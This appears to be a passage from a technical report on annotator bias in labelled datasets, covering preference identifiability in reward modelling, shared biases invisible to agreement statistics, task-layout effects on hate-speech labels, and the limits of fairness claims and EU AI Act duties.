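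If each person makes only one choice between two answers, we can't learn how preferences are distributed, even from infinitely many people. For example, if half of them give length a weight of 3 and half give it −3, any two answers split the vote 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared about length. With three answers of lengths −1, 0 and 1, the long and short answers each win about 48% of the time and the medium one 5%. If nobody cared about length, each would win a third of the time.

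Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 result in econometrics by Fox and others. With infinitely many people making one choice each, the distribution of weights is identifiable under four conditions:

- Each choice offers at least three answers.
- The features vary freely over a range that includes zero.
- People's weights are independent of the answers they see.
- The distribution's moments are finite and don't grow too fast, which is true of most common distributions.

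The theorem doesn't require annotator IDs or named traits, so it could reveal a division nobody suspected, but only if annotators divide over a feature the team has included. The independence condition could also fail if annotators write their own prompts, since people with different tastes may ask about different things.

Many varied choices between two answers can also work if the team knows which choices came from the same person. The number of choices required grows with the number of features, and Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model. Each person would need to judge at least that many different pairs, each more than once, because the calculation uses the probability of each choice.

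Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether choices among three answers, rather than two, help an algorithm discover hidden types of user and train a model for each. They simulated users with three invented personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and each user made one choice. For the two opposites, the best models predicted choices correctly 58% of the time with three-way data, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way data. For the remaining personality, three-way data did slightly worse, at 63% compared with 65%. Models trained with the true types known reached 76%, 77% and 71%. The third answer therefore helped with the opposites, as the theory predicted, but the algorithm still learned the types poorly even when the data made them identifiable in principle.

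Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming known features. In their model, the utilities of a fixed list of answers follow a joint normal distribution across people, with correlations that show whether people who like one answer tend to like another. This is the information that separate spreads leave out. They prove that for three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same two-way choices. Three-way choices identify both, apart from shifts and changes of scale that no choice could reveal. (They also assume that the utilities have no redundancy beyond those shifts.)

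Suppose three answers each win half of their two-way comparisons. If people's views of them are unrelated, each should win a third of the three-way choices. If two of the answers are nearly identical and appeal to the same people, those two will each win about a quarter and the other answer will win about half. But learning how people's views of different answers are correlated takes a lot of data, because every pair of answers has to appear in many comparisons. A list of 1,000 answers contains 499,500 pairs, and a chatbot produces new answers for every prompt.

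If the team already knows the types, it can recover the ranking by average utility from the comparisons where everyone agrees. Shirali and colleagues prove this for a finite number of equally common types whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one person of each type judging every comparison. With enough data, training a chatbot directly on the unanimous comparisons gives the best policy for average utility, because the odds that everyone agrees on one answer depend on the sum of their utility differences.

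In the student-aid example, each comparison would need four students who don't need aid and one who does. The sum for the other advice is 4 × 1 − 10 = −6, so unanimous groups choose the aid information e⁶, or about 400, times as often. But only about 0.5% of groups are unanimous, so the team would discard nearly all its data. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, no training loss of this direct kind that uses the other comparisons is guaranteed to reach the right policy. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

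Both approaches infer how much people care from how rarely they choose against their own preference, so a careless annotator looks like one with weak feelings. Both also require knowing each annotator's type, and a team that has never thought of income wouldn't know to include the one student in five who needs the grant.

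## Biases that every annotator shares

Weighting, error tables and clustering all depend on differences between annotators. A bias that everyone in the pool shares causes no disagreement, so the labels look cleaner than they would if only half the pool had it.

The argument that no correction of finished labels can detect such a bias has four steps:

1. A correction afterwards works from a table of labels, annotator IDs and recorded traits.
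2. A shared bias shifts everyone's labels alike, so it adds no differences to the table.
3. An unbiased pool judging one set of items and a biased pool judging another can therefore produce the same table.
4. A correction gives the same result whenever it gets the same table, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

### Two pools with the same labels

Suppose three annotators label 100 comments from one website as sarcastic or sincere, and 30 of the comments are sarcastic. These annotators recognise sarcasm well, with only occasional slips. Three other annotators label 100 comments from a second website, where 50 are sarcastic. Twenty of those 50 use dry understatement, which none of the three recognises as sarcasm. The two groups of annotators have the same mix of ages, genders and political parties.

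| Who marked the comment sarcastic | Number of comments | Really sarcastic, first website | Really sarcastic, second website |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Two of the three (one comment per pair) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only one (one comment each) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 67 | 0 | 20 |

Majority vote gives the wrong label to 20 comments on the second website and to none on the first. But a correction can use only the first two columns, which are the same for both websites.

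Any two annotators in either pool agree on 96 of the 100 comments, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, enough for both pools to pass a threshold such as 0.8. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers in education for accepting labels mechanically once kappa passes such a threshold.

Dawid and Skene's model would estimate for both pools that 30% of the comments are sarcastic, and that each annotator catches 96% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would be at least 96% confident about every comment and would reproduce the table exactly, so checking the model's fit would reveal no problem. The second pool violates the model's assumption of independent errors, because all three people miss the same 20 comments. But the model is fitted only to their answers, so the "true label" it recovers is whether a comment sounds sarcastic to these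 three people, and their errors relative to that label do look independent.

The model can be very confident even when annotators disagree. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two collections of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The model's confidence was above 99% for 92% of the items in one collection and 98% of those in the other.

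Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They accept agreement as one sign of consistent labels but not as evidence of correct ones, because annotators may all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a classroom project that defines engagement as raising a hand. Its annotators can agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is quietly paying attention.

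### Objections to the first two steps

The team has the comments as well as the table, and someone who read the 67 comments that nobody marked might notice the dry ones. But this reader would in effect be a fourth annotator, whose judgement wasn't in the table, and a reader who also misses dry understatement wouldn't notice them.

If the labels are meant to represent a population's views, reading the comments may not reveal a bias that all the annotators share, because the same labels on the same comments can be right for one population and wrong for another. Suppose annotators mark 30 of 100 comments offensive. Most users of one website would mark the same 30, while most users of another would mark those and 20 more. The labels are right for the first website but miss 20 comments for the second.

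A more practical objection is that few biases are perfectly shared. Suppose the second pool had 20 annotators, one of whom recognised dry understatement. The table would then contain a trace of the bias, but Dawid and Skene's model would treat it as that annotator's error. This annotator flags 20 of the 70 comments that the majority calls sincere, so the model would estimate a false-alarm rate of about 29%, by far the worst in the pool. A team that removed the annotators rated least accurate would lose the only one whose labels could have exposed the bias.

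### Information that the table lacks

The argument doesn't apply once a team collects new information. On a factual question, the best addition is a set of trusted reference answers. Here the writers of the comments can supply them, because they know whether they were being sarcastic. Suppose the team asked the writers of ten of the 70 comments that the second pool labelled sincere. It would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that was sarcastic. If mistakes were rarer, with only one in 50 of the "sincere" labels wrong, the team would need about 150 answers for a 95% chance of finding one.

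Most teams have no one to ask who knows the true labels. Harvey and colleagues point out that if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need annotators. Reference answers are often experts' labels for a sample of the items, which are expensive and only a proxy for the truth. If the experts also miss dry understatement, their labels will match the annotators' wrong ones, and the team will become more confident in its mistake.

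Labels can also be checked against later outcomes. Thomas and colleagues recommend testing whether labels predict the result they are supposed to predict, and whether a tutoring system trained on them improves learning more than a reasonable alternative. If students whom annotators labelled "disengaged" learn as much as everyone else, the label is probably missing something. Such checks can take months and may need a control group. They also suit some labels better than others. A website could compare its labels for offensive content with users' complaints, but people who complain are not a random sample of those who were offended.

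A team could also recruit annotators from elsewhere. Thomas and colleagues suggest that agreement on a difficult question means more when the annotators have different professional backgrounds, presumably because they are less likely to share a blind spot. But recruitment costs money, and the team has to guess where to find people without the bias. If the new annotators disagree with the old ones, the team still doesn't know which group is right. Using a language model instead costs less, but the model may have learned from people with the same bias. Thomas and colleagues list circular validation among the risks of using such models as annotators and judges.

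Finally, the team can change how it presents the task and see whether the labels change. This is often the cheapest check, since the team can use its usual annotators and relabel only a sample of the items. This method has revealed several biases that agreement statistics would not have shown.

### When the task suggests an answer

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, at least 11 annotators judged each object in four collections of photographs. The usual version of the task suggested a class, such as "cup". In the shuffled version, which suggested no class, 11 annotators labelled 1,000 randomly chosen objects per collection, or per category for the COCO collection. The table shows the average share of annotators who chose the class that the usual version would suggest.

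| Objects | With the suggestion | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 90.2% | 73.4% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 91.4% | 77.2% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC, everyday scenes | 91.5% | 84.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 88.8% | 82.7% | +6.1 |
| COCO, people | 87.6% | 88.3% | −0.7 |
| KITTI, street scenes | 86.8% | 88.6% | −1.8 |

The researchers think the suggestion's effect depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. A small, blurry bowl could be mistaken for a cup, while few other things look like a person. The two versions differed in the order of the objects as well as the suggestion, so some of the gap may come from the monotony of confirming one class after another.

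For kitchen items, the suggestion led more annotators to give the same answer, so a team that judged quality by agreement would probably have preferred the biased labels. The researchers' correction reduced the suggestion's effect from 16.8 to 7.2 points for kitchen items and from 7.0 to 3.2 for Pascal VOC. But they chose the correction's settings by comparing the two versions, so it required the extra labels, which took about twice as long per answer to collect. They considered this too expensive for the whole dataset.

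They also asked three experts to check samples of the final labels. The experts rated how likely it was that each object belonged to the proposed class, so they too saw a suggestion. If it influenced them, their answers would have some of the same bias.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment on how 2,784 Americans checked suggested answers. Participants checked ten carbon-emission figures from tables in company reports and were told that an AI system had produced the figures. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply it made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The researchers warn that when several annotators see the same suggestion, their agreement can make the annotations look more accurate than they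 are.

### When the layout changes the labels

Questions can influence annotators without suggesting an answer. *Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) varied how 1,007 annotators were asked to label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
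| Hate speech first, then offensiveness if the answer was no | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensiveness first, then hate speech if the answer was yes | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

Some of these differences may come from annotators saving effort. In each version, the labels shifted towards the answer that avoided a second question, which was "yes" when the first question was about hate speech and "no" when it was about offensiveness.

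The order of the tweets seemed to matter even more. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a talk about the same experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) reported that annotators labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder ones, but only 33% after seeing worse ones. If every annotator sees the tweets in the same order, they all share that shift. They also reported that annotators accounted for 3% of the variability in the labels, but this figure covers only differences between annotators, so a shift that affects everyone equally adds nothing to it.

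In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested layouts on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five versions of a task with 3,000 tweets. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet got three labels per version. Everyone answered both questions about each tweet they saw, so no answer could shorten the task.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
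|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensiveness | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensiveness and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensiveness for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensiveness for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Reversing the order of the two questions for each tweet changed the share of hate speech by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. That fits the idea that annotators had been avoiding the second question, though the two experiments used different samples of tweets.

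The layout also affected the models that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels. They measured agreement between the models' predictions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For offensiveness, models trained on labels from the four split layouts scored between 0.86 and 0.90 with one another, but only between 0.68 and 0.75 with the model trained on the one-screen labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

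None of this shows which layout is right. The shares of offensive tweets differ by up to 7.4 points, so if there is one correct share, at least one layout must be off by 3.7 points or more. Any or all of the five could be off by that much. A team that used only one layout would see no sign of a problem.

### When annotators don't know who is speaking

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines how annotators label tweets when they know nothing about the writer. It first reports that tweets in two widely used datasets were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive" if they appeared to be in African American English, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. A classifier trained on the first dataset wrongly called 46% of the harmless tweets in this dialect offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

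They then had Mechanical Turk workers relabel 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task, collecting five labels per tweet in each version. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw a program's estimate of the tweet's dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the writer's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the writer's likely race directly. No worker took part in more than one version. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

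| Version | Offensive to you? | Could it be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. (The tests also counted "maybe" answers, as half a yes.)

The lower figures may be closer to what speakers of the dialect would say, but the experiment can't confirm this. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the annotators' answers. Some annotators may have understood the tweets better, while others may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Telling these apart would require judgements from people who use the dialect, but about 75% of the workers in this study were white.

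### Biases from the task and biases from the people

Strictly speaking, a shift caused by a screen layout isn't an annotator bias, because it doesn't come from who the annotators are. It looks the same as one in a table of labels, but a team has to test and fix it differently. The team can assign layouts at random, so a difference between the labels of two large groups shows the effect of the layout. If a bias comes from annotators failing to recognise dry humour, the team can't assign that ability at random, and it may need to recruit different people to fix the bias.

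Both kinds of influence can appear in a single project. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that labels in the 2022 hate speech experiment depended on the annotators' first language as well as the layout. In the emissions experiment, the requirement to supply a correct figure was part of the task, while attitudes towards AI were a trait, measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Those attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors. If every annotator in a pool were an AI enthusiast, their trust in AI would become a shared bias. Removing the AI suggestions from a sample of items would show that the suggestions influenced the annotators, but not why.

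The bias in Sap and colleagues' dialect experiment falls between those that every annotator shares and those that only some have. The task left out information about the writer, which affected annotators who didn't already have it, but someone who had grown up with the dialect might not have needed to be told.

### Why somebody has to suspect the bias first

All these experiments measured biases that somebody had already named, so the researchers had a reason to change the details they changed. Survey methodologists had known for decades that the order and wording of questions affect answers. Earlier work on image labelling had found that annotators accept suggestions too readily. Sap and colleagues had already seen the correlation with dialect in existing datasets.

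With reference answers, a team has less need to suspect a particular bias in advance. If it asked the writers whether they were being sarcastic and trusted their answers, it could find the 20 missed comments without ever having thought about dry understatement. It would still have to work out what those comments had in common to prevent the same mistake in its next dataset.

A team can also test several suspicions at once. It could randomise ten details of the task, such as the order of the questions or the position of the buttons, and compare half of the labels with the other half for each detail. This requires no extra labels. As with a long survey of annotators, some differences would appear by chance, so the team should repeat the test for any surprising result. But the test covers only the details the team chose to randomise, so if the annotators all miss dry understatement, moving the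 buttons won't reveal it.

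## What may be claimed about the fairness of labelled data

Teams that correct their labels usually want to say so in the dataset's documentation, and they may be tempted to call the labels "fair". That could mean that annotators from every group had a say in the labels, that annotators applied the same standard to posts about every group of people, or that a model trained on the labels treats people fairly. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

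In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe fairness as "essentially contested", because people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. They argue that recent debates about mathematical definitions of fairness are really debates about values. Nobody can check a claim that data are "fair" until the team making it explains which kind of fairness it means.

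### Three claims that can come apart

Suppose a website recruits annotators who match its users on every recorded trait. Immigrants make up a tenth of both groups. All of the immigrant annotators and 40% of the others mark a certain insult against immigrants as offensive. That is 46% of the pool, so the majority label is "not offensive". An equally harsh insult against pensioners is marked offensive by 60% of the pool, so its majority label is "offensive". The labels therefore apply a looser standard to insults against immigrants, even though the annotators match the users. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views* makes the general point that majority labels can systematically underrepresent minority annotators' views.

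Conversely, three employees with similar backgrounds could apply a written policy evenly to posts about both groups, even if nobody outside the company had any say.

Even if both claims are true, the trained model may treat people unfairly. For example, it may wrongly block more posts in some users' dialect because its training data contained few of them. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with human annotators on content moderation. The models matched human judgements least for the demographic group with the most annotators, 169 people. The researchers suspect that the mismatch comes from pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from huge amounts of general text. If so, recruiting more annotators from that group is unlikely to fix it.

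A model can also be fairer than its training labels, for instance if the team adjusts it afterwards using a small set of trusted labels.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Annotators from every group had a say | The makeup of the pool and the population, and the rule for merging labels |
| Annotators applied the same standard to posts about every group | Trusted labels for a sample of posts about each group |
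| The model treats people fairly | The model's errors for each group, measured against trusted labels |

Most of the corrections for annotator bias concern the first row. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) states that PAIR balances annotators' characteristics, not sensitive features of the items they label. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* instead adjusts the merged labels towards demographic parity, which means equal shares of positive labels across groups. But applying the same standard to every group can produce unequal shares. If 30% of posts about immigrants and 25% of posts about pensioners really are toxic, the team could equalise the shares only by mislabelling some posts. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) covers both annotators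 and the people a text targets, by modelling how their demographics relate.

### From a corrected difference to "fair"

Claims of fairness often rest on an argument like this:

1. Labels differed by a trait, such as annotators' party.
2. The correction removed that difference.
3. So the data are fair.

The difference in step 1 may be real, or it may come from the items each group happened to receive, as with the Hindu annotators in the hate speech corpus. A team can check this fairly easily by having both groups label the same items.

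Step 2 is harder to establish. With 100 annotators from each party and a comment that divides people evenly, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 14 percentage points either way, so a team could easily report "no significant difference" after its correction when a gap of 10 points remains. Removing the gap also doesn't guarantee a correct label, because both parties can agree on a wrong number, as they did in Jakobsen and colleagues' first experiment. Weighting doesn't change the gap, only how much each party counts.

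Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Within each party, the pool may still contain too many people who tolerate insults, which leaves a residual bias. All the annotators may also share a bias, and their labels can then look exactly like those of an unbiased pool. Finally, party is a trait of the annotators, not of the people the posts are about, so Democrats and Republicans could agree completely while both excuse insults against immigrants.

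### When a partial correction is an improvement

Removing one bias is often better than removing none, which is a good reason to make corrections. But if the remaining bias points the other way, the correction can increase the overall error, as in the earlier example, where weighting overly strict annotators' labels moved the rate further from the truth.

A correction can make labels more accurate overall and still distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 30% of posts about immigrants and 30% of posts about pensioners are toxic, but annotators label only 20% of each as toxic. They are lenient about insults to immigrants because of their party mix, and about insults to pensioners because of a hidden trait. When the team corrects for party, the rate for immigrants rises to 30%, while the rate for pensioners stays at 20%. One rate is now correct, but the dataset shows a gap of 10 percentage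 points that doesn't exist.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem in causal inference. The biases from two factors cancel exactly, so the unadjusted comparison is unbiased, but adjusting for either factor alone creates bias. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) shows when adjusting for a genuine source of bias increases the total bias.

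*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data harmed the model's fairness considerably more than having too few examples from the group. Once 20% of the group's positive labels were changed, leaving the group out of the training data altogether was preferable. A partial correction that adds more data about the group without fixing the labels could therefore make a model less fair.

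So the reply holds for a particular figure if the team has good reason to think the remaining errors don't run in the opposite direction, or if outside evidence shows that the corrected figure is closer to the truth. Even then, it supports a claim like "less affected by party", which is much weaker than "fair".

### Testing a model on the labels that trained it

A common fairness test compares a model's errors across groups. Equalised odds, for example, requires a toxicity classifier to catch the same share of toxic posts about each group and to wrongly flag the same share of harmless ones. The test counts errors by comparing the model's answers with labels, which usually come from the same annotators as the training data.

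If a filter reproduces the annotators' labels perfectly, the test finds no errors on posts about either group, and the filter passes. If the annotators missed a fifth of the toxic posts about immigrants, the filter misses them too, and the test counts each of those decisions as correct. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) observes that most fairness constraints implicitly treat the training data as faithful. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) measures fairness in the data instead of in a particular model, but it also uses the outcomes as recorded. Even a precise estimate of the difference between groups in the recorded labels can therefore be far from the difference in the correct labels.

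Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how wrong such a test can be. Their main result assumes that label errors go in one direction. In the case of toxic posts, annotators would sometimes overlook a toxic post but never flag a harmless one. Let *t* be the share of posts labelled toxic, *m* the share that annotators labelled toxic but the filter misses, and α the share that are toxic but labelled harmless. The measured miss rate is *m* ÷ *t*, and the true one lies within these limits:

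*m* ÷ (*t* + α) ≤ true miss rate ≤ (*m* + α) ÷ (*t* + α)

Suppose annotators labelled 30% of posts about immigrants toxic, and the filter misses a fifth of those, or 6% of all posts about immigrants. If another 5% are toxic but labelled harmless, the true miss rate is between 17% (0.06 ÷ 0.35) and 31% (0.11 ÷ 0.35), depending on how many of the mislabelled posts the filter misses. If the filter also misses 20% of toxic posts about pensioners, and those labels are correct, the measured gap between the two groups is zero, but the real gap could be 11 points.

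The filter's true miss rate is higher than the measured 20% if it misses more than 20% of the toxic posts that the annotators overlooked. That seems likely, because the filter learned from annotators who labelled such posts harmless.

Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The recorded label, however, is whether the police arrest them again. A standard test found no evidence that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at different rates. But the tool would fail the test if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught. When the researchers limited how many of these uncaught reoffenders could share a score, 30 were enough to make the tool fail.

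They also found the opposite case, in which a tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data clearly failed the test but would have passed if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended unnoticed. Those 1,001 would be 6.9% of all the white offenders who reoffended. These are worst-case arrangements of the hidden cases, and the real ones may affect the result less, but nobody can tell from the recorded labels which arrangement is real.

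A model that is fair on faulty labels is sometimes also fair on correct ones. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if the labels' error rates are the same for every group, a model that satisfies equalised odds on the faulty labels also identifies the same share of actual positives in each group. If the error rates differ between groups, a model can satisfy equalised odds on the faulty labels without being fair. The team could not assume equal error rates, because it was trying to find out whether annotators make the same errors on posts about each group.

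*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) offers a way to look for such differences without trusted labels, in a task where annotators outline objects in images. The method works for moderate bias, when the errors still stand out from the pattern in the images. The researchers describe its results as signs of possible bias, not estimates of the error rate. A small set of trusted labels can then confirm the bias directly.

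Small amounts of bias can be enough to make a fairness test uninformative. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 datasets that researchers often use to test fairness, and found that every one had at least one of three kinds of measurement bias. They calculated the range of fairness scores that different amounts of bias would allow. One model was trained on an American census dataset to satisfy equalised odds, and its worst possible fairness gap reached the maximum when up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing.

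Demographic parity was the most robust measure tested. This isn't surprising, since demographic parity compares only how often the filter flags posts about each group, not whether the flags are right. For the same reason, it can't show whether the filter misses a larger share of the toxic posts about immigrants than of those about other groups.

A better approach is to collect several imperfect measures of the same thing. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed data on an American health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their health. Correcting the predicted costs for race only slightly reduced the racial gap in chronic conditions. Combining eight measures, including costs, blood pressure and diabetes severity, in a statistical model of underlying health largely removed the unfairness. The model also estimated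 that care for white patients cost 21.9% more than care for equally healthy black patients.

A labelling team could similarly combine annotators' labels with user complaints and moderators' decisions. But the model assumes that errors in the different measures are independent once the true value is fixed, much as Dawid and Skene assumed for annotators. If annotators, complainants and moderators all overlook the same insults, combining them won't help. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can create "a false sense of security".

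### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

A team can't prove that no hidden trait has biased its labels, but it can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong such a trait would have to be to change a result.

Suppose that, after weighting by party, annotators label 30% of posts about immigrants and 25% of posts about pensioners as toxic. Suppose also that a hidden trait makes people 20 percentage points more likely to label posts about immigrants as toxic, but has no effect on how they label posts about pensioners. If the trait is 25 percentage points more common among the annotators than among the site's users, it adds 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, to the rate for posts about immigrants. This accounts for the whole gap, so the site's users would have labelled 25% of the posts about each group as toxic.

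Many other combinations have the same result:

| Trait's effect on posts about immigrants | How over-represented it must be to explain the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 points |
| 20 points | 25 points |
| 30 points | 17 points |
| 50 points | 10 points |

If the trait affects posts about both groups, the gap changes by the difference between the two effects. Effects of 30 points on posts about immigrants and 10 points on posts about pensioners would change the gap by 20 points, as would an effect of 20 points on posts about immigrants alone. A trait that raises both rates equally makes both wrong but leaves the gap unchanged.

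The hidden trait can also mask a gap. Suppose the labels mark 25% of posts about immigrants and 25% of posts about pensioners as toxic, and the trait makes people 20 points *less* likely to call posts about immigrants toxic. If the trait is again over-represented among the annotators by 25 points, the site's users would mark 30% of the posts about immigrants and 25% of those about pensioners as toxic. So neither equal rates in the labels nor the earlier five-point gap can establish whether the site's users would mark posts about the two groups at different rates.

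To avoid guessing about hidden traits, the team could calculate bounds that assume nothing about them. If 1,000 of the site's million users label the posts, the other 999,000 could in principle mark every post toxic, or none. So the rate among all users for posts about immigrants could be anywhere from 0.03% to 99.93%, and the gap between the groups anywhere from about −99.9 to 99.9 points. These bounds are certain to hold but too wide to be useful. Fawkes and colleagues still recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding more later, because this shows which assumptions are responsible for the result.

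Trusted labels for a sample of posts narrow the range a great deal. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that if raters' errors may depend on one another, their answers alone yield only bounds, and that outside checks on accuracy are what narrow them. The paper deals with language models as raters, but the reasoning also applies to people. Suppose a trusted sample shows that annotators catch at least 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless ones. Let *s* be the share of toxic posts they catch and *f* the share of harmless posts they flag. Then

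true rate = (labelled rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

The true rate is between 26% and 38% for posts about immigrants, and between 21% and 31% for posts about pensioners. The gap could therefore be anything from −5 to 16 points. If the team assumes that annotators are equally accurate on posts about both groups, the range shrinks to between 5 and 7 points. Nearly all of that precision comes from the assumption, so a team that wants to claim equal accuracy needs a trusted sample for each group.

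Some posts may have no single correct label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) calculates every result that defensible labels for such texts could produce. If 26% of posts about immigrants and 21% of posts about pensioners are clearly toxic, and another 8% of each could reasonably go either way, the gap is between −3 and 13 percentage points. More annotators wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from the ambiguity of the posts rather than from uncertainty about how people would label them.

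### Using recorded traits as a yardstick

Recorded traits give a rough idea of whether a hidden trait with an effect of 20 points and an imbalance of 25 points is plausible. Suppose the Republican share of the pool is 20 points too high before weighting, and being Republican changes the toxic rate for posts about immigrants by 12 points more than it changes the rate for posts about pensioners. Party would then have shifted the gap by 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024, or 2.4 points. A hidden trait would have to shift the gap about twice as much to explain all five points that remain after weighting.

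*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* offers a formal version of this comparison, called benchmarking. Researchers remove one recorded trait at a time from the weights and see how much the weights change, and how closely the change is related to people's answers. They also calculate a robustness value, which ranges from 0 to 1:

robustness value = ½ × (√(*a*² + 4*a*) − *a*)

*a* = (estimate − threshold)² ÷ (variance of the answers × variance of the weights)

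The threshold is the estimate at which the conclusion would change. The result is the share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the answers that the error from omitting a trait would have to explain to move the estimate to that threshold. In a 2020 election poll in Michigan that had Joe Biden ahead by 4.57 points, the result was 0.11. In a North Carolina poll that had him behind by 0.37 points, it was 0.01, so a very weak omitted trait could have changed the predicted winner.

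Benchmarking compares a possible hidden trait with the recorded ones, so its value depends on which traits were recorded. In Sap and colleagues' first study, the correlation with ratings of anti-Black posts was about three times as large for racist beliefs as for gender. A team that had recorded only gender might have dismissed a hidden trait three times as strong as implausible, and so missed the one that mattered most. Several weaker hidden traits could also add up. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that benchmarking can't rule out omitted factors, and is most useful when researchers already have a good idea of what drives selection.

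### What to document

Other people can repeat these calculations only if the team publishes the necessary figures. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are standard descriptions of language datasets that include who the annotators were. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites their proposal alongside *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes similar descriptions for datasets in general. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for crowdsourced annotation that covers decisions from the wording of the task to the dataset's release.

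A list of annotators' demographics is useful, but readers can't infer much about bias from it alone. For each recorded trait, the team should also report its share of the population, its effect on the labels for each group of posts, and the number of annotators used to estimate that effect. The team should name the target population and the rule for merging labels. It would also help to list traits that the team considered but didn't record. With a line such as "Nobody asked about political views", later users would know that this bias is documented but unmeasured.

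Some of these traits are hard to record because annotators may have good reason not to tell a labelling company their religion or sexuality, and because in small groups a few traits can identify a person. Guessing traits from names or photographs is a poor substitute. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) tested five programs that infer people's demographics and used the results in an algorithm for fair rankings. Errors in the inferred demographics could invalidate the algorithm's fairness guarantees and often harmed vulnerable groups.

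### What European law requires and allows

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but probably not an ordinary website's filter for offensive comments.

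These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

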